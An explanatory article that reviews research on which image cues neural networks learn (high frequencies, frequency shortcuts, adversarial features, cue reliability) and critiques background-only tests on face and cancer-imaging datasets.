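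Researchers in image forensics, who try to work out where a picture came from and how it was altered, have built networks around this principle. *Image Processing Operations Identification via Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) describes a network that identifies which editing operation was applied to a picture. The network first applies four fixed high-pass filters, which remove most of the scene. When the researchers let training adjust the filters instead, accuracy was unstable early on but ended up similar, so a network can learn workable filters of this kind by itself.

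Another forensic network, in *Distinguishing Computer-generated Graphics from Natural Images Based on Sensor Pattern Noise* (2018), separates photographs from computer graphics by the faint pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every picture. It worked on patches of 650 by 650 pixels and did better with a high-pass layer. Its accuracy on full-size images could reach 100%. The filter's benefit makes sense given the sums above, because the scene varies between pictures and hides the weak pattern. When a cue is in the fine grain, as here, high-pass filtering can remove more of the scene than of the cue.

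### What the eye passes on

Vision scientists measure how well people see ripples of different spacing by lowering each ripple's contrast until the viewer can only just detect it. The usual measure is Michelson contrast, the difference between the brightest and darkest points divided by their sum. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the contrast at that threshold. Plotted against spatial frequency, it forms a rough upside-down U, as Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity*. Sensitivity reaches zero near the limit of visual acuity, where even black and white stripes merge into grey.

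Frequencies here are in cycles per degree of visual angle, so they depend on how large the picture looks to the viewer. *Beauty and the beholder* puts the average peak in contrast sensitivity near 4 cycles per degree, with individuals between 2 and 6, and says sensitivity falls sharply above the peak and more gently below it. The 15 people with normal vision in *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss* peaked at about 2.2 cycles per degree, where they could detect a contrast of about 0.65%. Such results vary partly because the sensitivity curve changes with the pattern's brightness, size and position on the retina, according to *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*.

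The loss at high frequencies begins in the eye. Its optics blur the image, and the retina samples it with a limited density of light-sensitive cells. Each nerve cell behind them pools light from a small area, so only the cells with the smallest areas can respond to the finest ripples.

A network's input goes through none of these stages. A ripple one grey level high reaches the first layer's filters at the same strength whether it repeats 5 or 100 times across the image.

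Whether people can see fine detail in an image depends partly on viewing distance. In one widely used comparison of people and networks, the pictures were 3 degrees across. At that size, 50 cycles per image width is about 17 cycles per degree, where the contrast sensitivity curve has fallen steeply. If the same picture fills 20 degrees, which is about 21 centimetres wide seen from 60 centimetres away, the same detail falls at 2.5 cycles per degree, near the curve's peak. A radiologist can therefore bring most of the surviving frequencies into the visible range by zooming in. If they are still hidden, the reason is low contrast, which depends on the screen as well as the eye.

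### What the screen passes on

An ordinary display has 256 grey levels. If its brightness is proportional to the pixel value, one step up from mid-grey is a contrast of about 0.4%, which is below the 0.65% threshold even at the best frequency. These steps are still too coarse for measuring the most sensitive part of human vision, so Tardif and colleagues added fine random variation to their test patterns to simulate intermediate levels. Screens also differ in range. White was about 740 times as bright as black in one of their laboratories and about 100 times as bright in the other, so the same file would have had different contrast in the two rooms.

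Rounding for display affects high-pass images most, because their values are so small. A common method, given in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (2020), subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original and adds back a mean grey, which shifts the values without amplifying their differences. When the software rounds to whole grey levels for display, any variation of less than half a level around a whole-number grey disappears, but a network can take the unrounded values as input.

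Multiplying the values before display, as with the row of eight pixels, can make structure visible again. This adds no information, because anyone could undo the multiplication. Researchers routinely make a similar adjustment for networks, shifting and scaling pixel values to match the training images. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) left this step out in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, and only 20 of their 76 networks could name more than half of a set of low-contrast pictures, even with no noise added. A fair comparison would let the human viewer stretch the contrast too.

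Gichoya and colleagues' statement that their high-pass X-rays had no discernible anatomy therefore applies to the images as displayed. Enlarging and stretching them might make some rib borders reappear as thin lines. Without a test in which radiologists could do both, it is unclear how much of the gap between network and viewer comes from human vision and how much from the way the images were displayed. Stretching would not make every cue visible. It would show the grain in the example above, but a 5% difference in the grain's strength would probably still be hard to spot.

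### The frequencies people and networks use

A viewer may be able to detect a ripple without using it to recognise anything. Subramanian and colleagues used critical band masking to compare the frequencies that people and networks use for recognition. This technique adds noise to an image in one narrow band of frequencies at a time. The less noise it takes to ruin recognition, the more the viewer depends on that band.

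They used 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, in grey, with contrast cut to 20%. They added noise at four strengths in seven frequency bands, each an octave wide, so that its highest frequency was double its lowest. With the noise-free pictures, this made 29 conditions. Fourteen people, recruited online, each saw all the images and had unlimited time to choose a category. The 76 already trained networks did the same task without retraining.

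For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve across the bands and measured its width at half its height. They call this range of frequencies the viewer's channel. The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98. The researchers summarise this as two to four times the human width, although the widest channel was nearly six times as wide.

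People's channel typically peaks between 28 and 56 cycles per image. A one-octave channel centred on 40, for example, runs from about 28 to 57. A high-pass filter of diameter 100 removes everything below 50, including most of the band people rely on, while a network with a channel several octaves wide can also use higher frequencies. This may be part of the reason people do so badly on images filtered this way, though the measurements are for photographs of everyday objects, and radiologists reading X-rays may use a different band.

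Networks with narrower channels also tended to classify by shape, as people do, when a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The channel's width, centre and noise sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variation in this tendency between networks. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes, widened the networks' channels further, making them less like people's.

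Masking is only indirect evidence of where a network gets its information, since a network tested without retraining may fail simply because the noise is unfamiliar. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that deleting frequencies gives different results from masking them, even in people. Their noise bands were an octave wide, too coarse to resolve a much narrower channel. A curve six octaves wide covers nearly the whole range tested, so its exact width is uncertain. But the fitting alone is unlikely to explain a more than twofold gap in all 76 networks.

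Wolff and colleagues removed fine detail from a network's input to see whether its mistakes became more human. They used a large network trained on images and captions, and compared it with people who had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if two viewers fail on the same images no more often than chance and 1 if they always fail on the same images. Two people score 0.43 on average. The network's score with people rose from 0.28 on ordinary pictures to 0.37 on blurred ones, without retraining. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average.

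Part of that gain may come from the matching accuracy, since a viewer who makes few mistakes can't share many with someone who makes more. But the best blur also resembled human contrast sensitivity at such short viewing times, and filtering with the measured sensitivity curve did almost as well, at 0.365. An automated search for the filter that maximised error consistency also produced a low-pass filter.

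Their best blur had a width of 2.5 pixels, which halves the strength of ripples at about 17 cycles per image and leaves 0.2% at 50 cycles. A high-pass filter of diameter 100 keeps the ripples above 50 cycles, so nearly everything it keeps belongs to the part of the image that made this network less like a hurried human viewer.

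## Which cues do networks learn when several would work?

A network could tell photographs of zebras from photographs of ships by outline, colour or fine texture. High-pass images may contain enough information for the task, but a network trained on whole photographs need not use it. Three accounts of what networks learn have some experimental support. The high-frequency account is that networks rely more on fine detail, which would explain why changes too slight for people to notice can disrupt their predictions. The simplicity account is that networks learn whichever rule is easiest to learn, whatever image frequencies it uses, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The reliability account is that networks use the cue that best predicts the label in their training data.

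### Early evidence for high frequencies

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suspected that networks could score well on new photographs without learning what the objects in them were, because training and test photographs shared superficial statistics. To test this, they altered the frequencies in the photographs while keeping them recognisable to a person.

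They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One version of each dataset went through a low-pass filter. Another lost about a tenth of its frequencies, chosen at random but the same in every image. Jo and Bengio trained a 200-layer CNN on each version and tested it on all of them. The error rates for CIFAR-10 were:

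| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on randomly filtered images had the largest gap, 28 percentage points. A 92-layer network had a gap of the same size, so extra depth didn't narrow it.

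The low-pass column provides the most evidence about which cues the networks used. A network trained on low-pass images had an error rate of 7.1% on them, so the low frequencies were nearly sufficient. The network trained on intact photographs had received the same low frequencies, but its error rate on low-pass images was 23.4%. Either it relied on fine detail that it could have done without, or the unfamiliar look of the filtered images caused the errors.

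The high-frequency account fits SVHN less well. Going by the areas of the circles, the filter kept about 37% of the frequency coefficients on CIFAR-10 and about 6% on SVHN. Yet the error of networks trained on intact images rose by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6 on SVHN. If networks preferred fine detail on every dataset, the harsher filter should have raised the error more. The strokes of a digit are coarse, which is probably why the SVHN network could classify digits without fine detail.

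Training on all three versions shrank the CIFAR-10 gap to about 2 points. Jo and Bengio thought this network had merely adapted to three kinds of image statistics, and doubted that it had learned anything deeper about objects. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it. They also used a single random seed and relied on their own inspection to judge that the filtered objects were still recognisable.

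Two years later, Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on nearly invisible fine detail. Because they retrained the networks, the result doesn't show a preference for that detail. In the same experiments, accuracy fell far more rapidly when the team removed low frequencies than when it removed high ones. A network that received only about the lowest 4% of the frequency coefficients scored 70.8%, compared with 76.2% for one that received whole photographs. A network retrained on pictures that were little more than globs of colour scored over 30%.

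### Predictive patterns that a small change can reverse

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated such failures as aberrations.

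They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

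In the earlier eight-pixel example, a fast wave marked the category, and the alternating sum was 16 or −16. Dividing the sum by 16 gives a feature that always equals the label. An attacker who may change each pixel by 3 grey levels can lower the sum by 24, from 16 to −8, which moves the feature from 1 to −0.5, so the feature is useful but not robust. If the slow wave had marked the category instead, with a strength of 34 in one category and −34 in the other, the same attack would have lowered its feature only from 1 to 0.89.

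To find out whether useful but non-robust features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a target category at random, say cat.
2. They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat.
3. They labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
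4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network reached good accuracy. Because the targets were random, only the slight alterations gave information about the label "cat"; the visible dog gave none. Whatever the network learned from the alterations must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

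In a companion experiment, the team rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When the team rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the trained network was accurate but had almost no resistance, so the vulnerability to attack came at least partly from the data.

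These experiments show that the patterns are sufficient cues and that ordinary networks respond to them. They don't show that networks prefer them to visible shapes, because the images were deliberately mislabelled to make the shapes useless. The patterns also aren't all high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks were fragile to changes at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest, and that the changes needed to fool adversarially trained networks were mostly low-frequency.

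Later work narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a network could learn nothing general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the hidden patterns are useful in general, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. According to a summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), research on this question found that the patterns worked in training with labels but did poorly when networks learned without labels or had to apply what they had learned to another task. Shortcuts that work well for one set of labels could easily behave this way.

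### Small sets of pixels, and guessing the dataset

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest part of an image that keeps a network confident. They started with a whole CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until few pixels were left. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough to keep confidence at 99% or more. Across three network designs, average confidence was slightly higher on the selected 5% than on the whole image. A test with four people supported the team's view that the selected pixels meant nothing to humans.

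The team then trained new networks only on such subsets, which contained 5% of each CIFAR-10 image or 10% of each ImageNet image, and reported minimal loss of accuracy. They concluded that the subsets contain real statistical patterns and that a network can learn these instead of the object.

That conclusion needs some caution because a network chose the pixels, and its choice could itself reveal the image's category. Carter and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting pixels by the first network's predicted category instead of the true one, but for an accurate network the two are nearly always the same. Random deletion avoids this problem, and Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet networks still reached 63.5% accuracy with a random 90% of the pixels gone. Much of the redundancy is therefore real, but "minimal loss" may overstate it.

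The subsets rarely worked for other networks. One network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second network of the same design, trained on the same images from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them, and networks of two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns are enough to classify CIFAR-10 images, and that the data don't determine which one a network learns. The search may also exaggerate the differences between networks, because it looks for subsets that work for one particular network. Two networks could rely on similar cues in whole images and still disagree about such odd fragments.

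Photographs also contain patterns unrelated to any object. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He trained networks to identify which dataset a photograph came from, and the networks did far better than chance. No animal or vehicle defines the right answer, so success depends on how people assembled each dataset, including which subjects they chose and how they processed the files. Researchers have run similar tests on X-rays from different hospitals.

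The follow-up, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), applied frequency filters and shuffling to the photographs. Shuffling separates cues that filters leave mixed. Scattering all the pixels at random preserves only the mix of colours, while rearranging patches of the picture also preserves the texture within each patch but not the layout of the scene. A network that can still name the dataset after pixel shuffling can therefore do so from colour alone.

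### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise one category. Wang and colleagues first studied how these shortcuts arise in artificial images whose frequencies they could control. They divided the spectrum into four bands and made four datasets, each with four categories. In each dataset, one category contained frequencies from a single band, two contained the other three bands, and the last contained all four. One of the two three-band categories also had a fixed set of diagonal ripples.

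A CNN generally learned the single-band category first, within the first few hundred training steps, even in the dataset where that category had only the highest frequencies. Earlier research had found that networks learn low frequencies first in regression, where they predict a quantity instead of a category. In these classification experiments, the order depended on which category was easiest to tell apart.

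The team also studied ImageNet-10, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. For each category and frequency, they counted the other categories that had less strength on average at that frequency and subtracted the number that had more. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, presumably because of their stripes, while hummingbirds scored low at almost every frequency. These two categories stood out early in training because networks were usually right when they answered "zebra", and they missed few hummingbirds.

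To find the shortcut for a category in a trained network, Wang and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They deleted one frequency from images of that category and recorded how much the network's loss rose.
2. They repeated this for every frequency and ranked the frequencies by the rise.
3. They kept the top 5% and deleted everything else from the test images of all ten categories.
4. They counted how many images of the category the network still recognised, and how many images of other categories it now assigned to it.

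They inferred a shortcut when both numbers were high. The ones below are among the clearest.

| Network and category | Category's own images recognised: whole / 5% of frequencies | Other images assigned to it: whole / 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, zebra | 96% / 80% | 0.2% / 12% |
| ResNet18, container ship | 94% / 54% | 1.3% / 19% |
| VGG16, container ship | 96% / 70% | 1.3% / 42% |
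| ResNet18 trained with replaced textures, Siamese cat | 96% / 98% | 1.1% / 55% |

The zebra result is convincing because the network still recognized most of the zebras and mislabeled relatively few other pictures as zebras. The Siamese cat result is much weaker, since that network labeled more than half of all the other pictures as Siamese cats. It may have had a default label for strange-looking input, like the network in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments that labeled almost any noisy image "bottle". The ranking can also make useful frequencies look unimportant, because if two frequencies carry the same evidence, deleting only one of them hurts the network's performance little.

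The shortcuts varied with the network and its training. The larger ResNet50 had a weaker shortcut for zebras but a new one for airliners. Among methods of varying the training images, AutoAugment weakened the shortcuts for zebras and container ships, while AugMix strengthened the one for ships. Wang and colleagues also report that shortcuts transfer between networks. A vision transformer, which is not based on convolution, recognised 92% of container ships from the frequencies selected for the ResNet18 trained with replaced textures. But that ResNet18 recognised only 6% of the ships from the same frequencies, so the two networks can hardly have shared a shortcut for ships.

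To test networks on changed data, Wang and colleagues collected 70 pictures in each of ten related categories, in styles such as cartoons, sketches and sculptures. Horses replaced zebras, tabby cats replaced Siamese cats, and fishing vessels replaced container ships. ResNet18 put 37% of all the pictures into the original category, but classified only 2 of the 70 horses as zebras. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned stripes and ignored the animal's shape. That is a harsh standard, since a person wouldn't call a horse a zebra either. Their other example, in which a network confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, is better evidence.

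They also warn that a shortcut can make a network look better than it is if the cue is also present in the new data. The fishing vessel results support this moderately well, with above-average scores in five of the six networks. The tabby cat results hardly support it, because tabby cats scored above average only in the network trained with replaced textures, and by less than one percentage point.

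### When networks settle on the worse cue

Much of this research used images of everyday objects, which have characteristic shapes. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images whose correct label depends on a repeated fine pattern, such as fabrics, types of ground and microscope slides of bowel tissue. They split each image into frequency components with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and ran two kinds of experiment.

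The first experiment changed only the test images, removing one frequency component at a time and recording the drop in a trained ResNet-50's accuracy. A few of the lowest frequencies accounted for most of the network's performance on textures, whereas on CIFAR-10 the drops were spread more evenly. Low frequencies hold most of an image's contrast, however, so removing one changes the image more than removing a high frequency does, which could partly explain the drops.

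The retraining experiment is harder to explain away. Şirin and colleagues trained new networks after removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on the texture datasets and from 84% to 88% on the tissue slides. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 0.6 points, little more than the variation between runs.

Deleting frequencies can't add information, so the networks trained on complete images had missed a better rule. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to background features such as shading and camera effects, which are few and simple, whereas the fine pattern consists of many small details. Rescaling may also have helped, because the team rescaled each filtered dataset separately, which made the surviving detail larger in the network's input. This would have made the detail easier to learn, though it was already present in the complete images.

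The low-frequency cues were also fragile. Light artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy on the texture datasets by as much as 70%, and training without the lowest frequencies recovered up to 40%. Shrinking the ground images from 224 to 56 pixels raised the share of accuracy that depended on the single lowest-frequency component from 28% to 47%.

This behaviour has a theoretical explanation. As Şirin and colleagues summarise it, Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that training a simple one-layer network strengthens simple features more than complex ones. If a feature is positive for every cat and negative for every dog, every example pushes its weight in the same direction. Another feature might be near zero for cats but either strongly positive or strongly negative for dogs. It separates cats from dogs just as well, but its weight grows slowly because the pushes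 from dogs with positive values and dogs with negative values cancel. Grain is similarly more complex than brightness, since a network needs extra steps to measure it.

A cue's early lead can then become permanent. With the usual loss for two categories, the update from an example is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. That probability is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once a simple cue has raised it to 0.99, the update is fifty times smaller, which leaves little signal for learning a better but slower cue. In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues called a closely related effect "gradient starvation".

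Şirin and colleagues also tested foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images that users then adapt to their own tasks. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a final layer on top, with and without the lowest frequencies in the images.

| Foundation model | Images | Effect of removing the lowest frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DinoV2 (86 million weights) | Types of ground | Accuracy rose by up to 1.5% |
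| DinoV3 (840 million) | Types of ground | Stable at first, then fell |
| CLIP (151 million), trained on images and text | Types of ground | Fell sharply |
| Hibou-L (300 million), trained on tissue | Tissue slides | Stable at first, then fell |
| CONCH (307 million), trained on tissue images and text | Tissue slides | Fell sharply |

Pretraining therefore reduced the problem in some models but did not reliably remove it. Şirin and colleagues describe CLIP and CONCH as heavily biased towards low frequencies, and suggest that training on captions rewards broad descriptions of objects. But accuracy may also have dropped sharply because the fixed part of each network had probably seen few images without low frequencies and could not adapt to them. The team's definition of a low-frequency shortcut also requires accuracy to improve after low frequencies are deleted, which clearly happened with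 only one of these five models, DinoV2.

Larger models did not always score higher on the tissue slides. A ResNet-50 with about 26 million weights, trained from scratch on images without the lowest frequencies, scored 88%, compared with 82% for CONCH and 90% for Hibou-L.

### How reliable a cue is during training

To measure the effect of reliability, researchers need to control how often a cue is right. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, did this by laying an artificial texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph. Every category had its own texture. With probability p, a training image got the texture of its own category, and otherwise that of a different one. For ten categories, the information that the texture gives about the label is

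$$I=\log_2 10+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{9}$$

The information the texture gives about the class is zero at p = 0.1, where the two match only by chance, and 3.32 bits at p = 1. The researchers then tested the networks on conflict images, such as a ship with the texture assigned to dogs, and counted how often the answer matched the object and how often the texture. They tested small CNNs trained from scratch and simple classifiers on top of seven fixed representations, most of them from pretrained networks.

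| p | Information in texture (bits) | Trained from scratch: object / texture | On fixed representations: object / texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 31% / 7% | 57% / 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 24% / 29% | 55% / 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 15% / 56% | 51% / 18% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 9% / 75% | 45% / 29% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 0% / 100% | 11% / 86% |

Reliability clearly matters, because the texture looked the same in every row and only its link to the label changed. But the networks could still favor a less reliable cue. At p = 0.75, the object matched the label in every training image and the texture in only three quarters of them, yet the networks trained from scratch followed the texture on 75% of conflict images and the object on 9%.

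These small networks recognised only 31% of objects even when the texture was useless, so a texture that was right three times in four was the more reliable cue for them. The classifiers on fixed representations could recognise about two thirds of the objects when the texture was absent, and at p = 0.75 they still followed the object more often. Which cue a network follows seems to depend on how reliable each cue is in the form that the network can already extract from the image.

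Ordinary accuracy can completely hide which cue a network has learned. Two classifiers on the same pretrained vision transformer both scored 89% when texture and object agreed as in training. On images where texture and object conflicted, the classifier trained at p = 0.5 scored 73%, while the one trained on degraded images with a perfectly reliable texture scored 4%. The second classifier still relied on texture despite the degradation because texture still predicted the label.

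Park and colleagues stress the reliability of a cue early in training, but their results show that an early advantage can disappear with further training. They took the networks trained from scratch at p = 0.10 and trained them further on images with a highly predictive texture. After a single pass, the share of conflict images that the networks classified by object fell from 31% to 5%. After 48 passes, every network classified all of them by texture. The textures were artificial and uniform, so networks may learn real cues more slowly.

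When Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy on images with impulse noise rose from 54% to 83%, but it fell from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% at low contrast. Noise makes fine detail less reliable, and the networks shifted towards low frequencies, which fog and low contrast disturb. Even training with random noise that had the frequency profile of fog lowered accuracy in heavy fog, from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the strength in photographs is at low frequencies.

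### Comparing the three accounts

| Finding | Preference for high frequencies | Easiest rule | Most reliable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks trained on intact photographs do badly on low-pass ones (Jo and Bengio) | Explains it | Explains it if fine texture is easy to learn | Explains it partly, as fine detail adds some accuracy |
| Networks learn the most distinctive category first, in any frequency band (Wang and colleagues) | Conflicts | Explains it | Does not explain the order |
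| Networks use low frequencies although higher ones predict better (Şirin and colleagues) | Conflicts | Explains it | Conflicts |
| Networks follow a texture that is right 75% of the time over an object that is always right (Park and colleagues) | Says nothing either way | Explains it | Conflicts |
| Making the texture less reliable turns networks back to the object (Park and colleagues) | Says nothing either way | Does not explain it alone | Explains it |
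| Noise in training shifts networks to low frequencies (Yin and colleagues) | Conflicts | Does not explain it alone | Explains it |

A general preference for high frequencies is the weakest of the three explanations, because it describes only some networks trained on some photographs, and the texture experiments found the opposite. Simplicity and reliability explain the results best when combined. A cue has to predict the label, and among the cues that do, training favours the ones a network can learn quickly.

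The combined account can become circular if "simple" just means "learned first". Wang and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring how much categories differ in frequency strength before any training. Shah and colleagues partly avoid it by defining simplicity mathematically, though for a toy problem. None of these studies provides a way to calculate which cue a large network would learn from a new set of photographs. Carter and colleagues' mismatched twin networks suggest that the outcome may depend partly on the random start.

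For medical images, the combined account predicts that a hidden cue matters most when the disease is hard to learn. A network gains little from a scanner's faint pattern when a fracture is easy to see. But if the signs of disease are complicated and the scanner's pattern is simple, the network may learn the scanner's pattern instead, even though the signs of disease would predict the diagnosis better.

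## How well do classifiers do on image regions that should hold no answer?

If a scanner's faint pattern predicts the diagnosis, it should do so even in parts of the image that show no disease. To look for such a pattern, researchers cut a small piece of background from the same place in every image, keep the labels, and train a new classifier on the pieces. In this background-only test, the classifier should do no better than guessing if the background is unrelated to the label. A score better than guessing on new images means something in the background differs between the categories.

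That conclusion holds only if the accuracy expected from guessing is estimated correctly and the background contains none of the disease. As with any retraining experiment, a high score also doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses the cue.

### Faces, objects and endoscopy images

Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance of Face Recognition Methods*, cut a rectangle without face or hair from every photograph in several collections and tried to identify the person from it. His program, which did not use a neural network, calculated 2,633 measures of each rectangle, such as texture and contrast, and gave the most weight to those that best distinguished the people. It then looked for the closest match among the training pictures.

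| Collection | People | Piece used (pixels) | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 20×20 | 2.5% | 79% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 25×200 | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 42×80 | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 42×80 | 2.6% | 58% |
| Essex | 100 | 42×100 | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 100×300 | 10% | 99% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 100×100 | 0.1% | 13.5% |

Some of these scores have ordinary explanations. Most of the ORL crops included a bit of clothing, and each person in the Essex collection was deliberately given a different background. The JAFFE score is more surprising because its crops look blank. The Yale B images have objects behind the faces, but these seem to be the same for everyone. The chance rates are sound, since each person in a collection had the same number of pictures.

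Shamir blames the way the photographs were taken, and suggests photographing each face on a different day. This would help if the cue was the session itself, for example its lighting or camera settings. He also proposes a correction for face-recognition scores:

$$P=C-\left(B-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

C is the accuracy on faces, B is the accuracy on background, N is the number of people and P is the corrected accuracy. On JAFFE, the correction subtracts 0.84. A program that looked only at faces and classified every one correctly would get a corrected score of 0.16, so the formula lowers a program's score for a cue it may never have used. The formula is more useful as a warning about the dataset than as an estimate of a program's true accuracy.

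Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, extended the test to nine collections of objects and scenes, using 20-by-20-pixel crops from the centre of each image. Accuracy was 70.6% on COIL-100, a set of a hundred objects photographed under controlled conditions, where guessing gives 1%. On PASCAL, which contains varied photographs from the internet, it was 7.6%, compared with 5.3% for guessing. A centre crop usually contains part of the object, so these results alone aren't evidence of a hidden cue. In the NEC Animals collection, which has a standard background, crops from the bottom right corner that contained no part of the object gave 33.7%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

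They also trained their program on crops from one collection and tested it on another. It told cars from animals with 63% to 73% accuracy within a collection, but 48% to 52% across collections. If the crops had shown recognisable bits of car or animal, some of that accuracy should have carried over. Most later background-only studies lack this very useful control.

Dhar and Shamir applied the test to CNNs and medical images in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy of deep convolutional neural networks* (2021). Erukude, Joshi and Shamir report two of the results in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024). On 20-by-20 background crops from Yale Faces B, a CNN reached 87.8%, compared with 3.57% for guessing. That guessing rate corresponds to 28 people, whereas the 2008 version of the task had ten. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy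 images, the CNN reached 30.75%, which is lower but still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing if the eight categories are equally common. Differences in equipment between the categories could explain the Kvasir result, but the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Thirteen cancer datasets

Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest medical version of the test in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer Pathology Images*, using thirteen public datasets of skin photographs, breast ultrasound, lung CT and stained tissue. The datasets are not all independent, because four are the same collection of breast tissue, BreakHis, at four magnifications, and three of the skin datasets share source images.

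The team cut five 20-by-20-pixel crops from every image, one from each corner and one from the centre. They reduced all labels to "cancer present" or "cancer absent" and enlarged the crops to 224 or 299 pixels. They then took four common CNNs pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs (ResNet50, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16) and trained them on each set of crops, usually for five passes.

Reported accuracies on crops are high, reaching 75.64% on the ultrasound set BreastMNIST, 88% on BreakHis and 93% on DermaMNIST, a set of skin photographs. On another skin set, ISIC-2017, VGG16 did slightly better on crops (80.5%) than on whole images (79.83%). Okonoda and colleagues conclude that the networks detect cancer from information unrelated to disease, and that standard accuracy figures for these datasets may be unreliable.

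However, they compare these accuracies with 50%, which is what guessing achieves when both answers are equally common. In most of these datasets one answer is more common, so the accuracies should instead be compared with the majority-class rate, the accuracy reached by always giving the more common answer.

### Checking the scores against a constant answer

A network that has learned nothing useful from its crops often gives the same answer for every image. All networks that give that same answer get exactly the same score, whichever corner their crops come from.

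VGG16 scored 73.08% on all four corners of BreastMNIST. *MedMNIST v2* (2021) describes a dataset of 780 images split 7:1:2, which leaves 156 for testing, and 73.08% is 114 of 156. VGG16 would get this score by calling every image cancer-free if 114 of them were. (Okonoda and colleagues describe an 80/10/10 split, which would leave 78 test images, and 57 of 78 is the same percentage.) The best score on any BreastMNIST crop, 75.64%, is 118 of 156, four more images. With so few test images, an accuracy near 73% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way from chance alone, so the best of twenty combinations of network and crop could easily be four images ahead by luck.

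On DermaMNIST, all four networks scored 93.42% on each of the four corners. In a follow-up, the same team balanced the dataset by cutting each category to 458 images, presumably the size of the smaller category in the training set. If DermaMNIST is divided 7:1:2 like BreastMNIST, about 7,010 of its 10,015 images are used for training. The smaller category would then make up 6.5% of the training images, and a network that always chose the larger category would score about 93.5%. The headline figure of 93% therefore seems to come from networks that never detected a cancer. It looks close to the 94% to 95% scored on whole images only because always choosing the larger category already scores so well.

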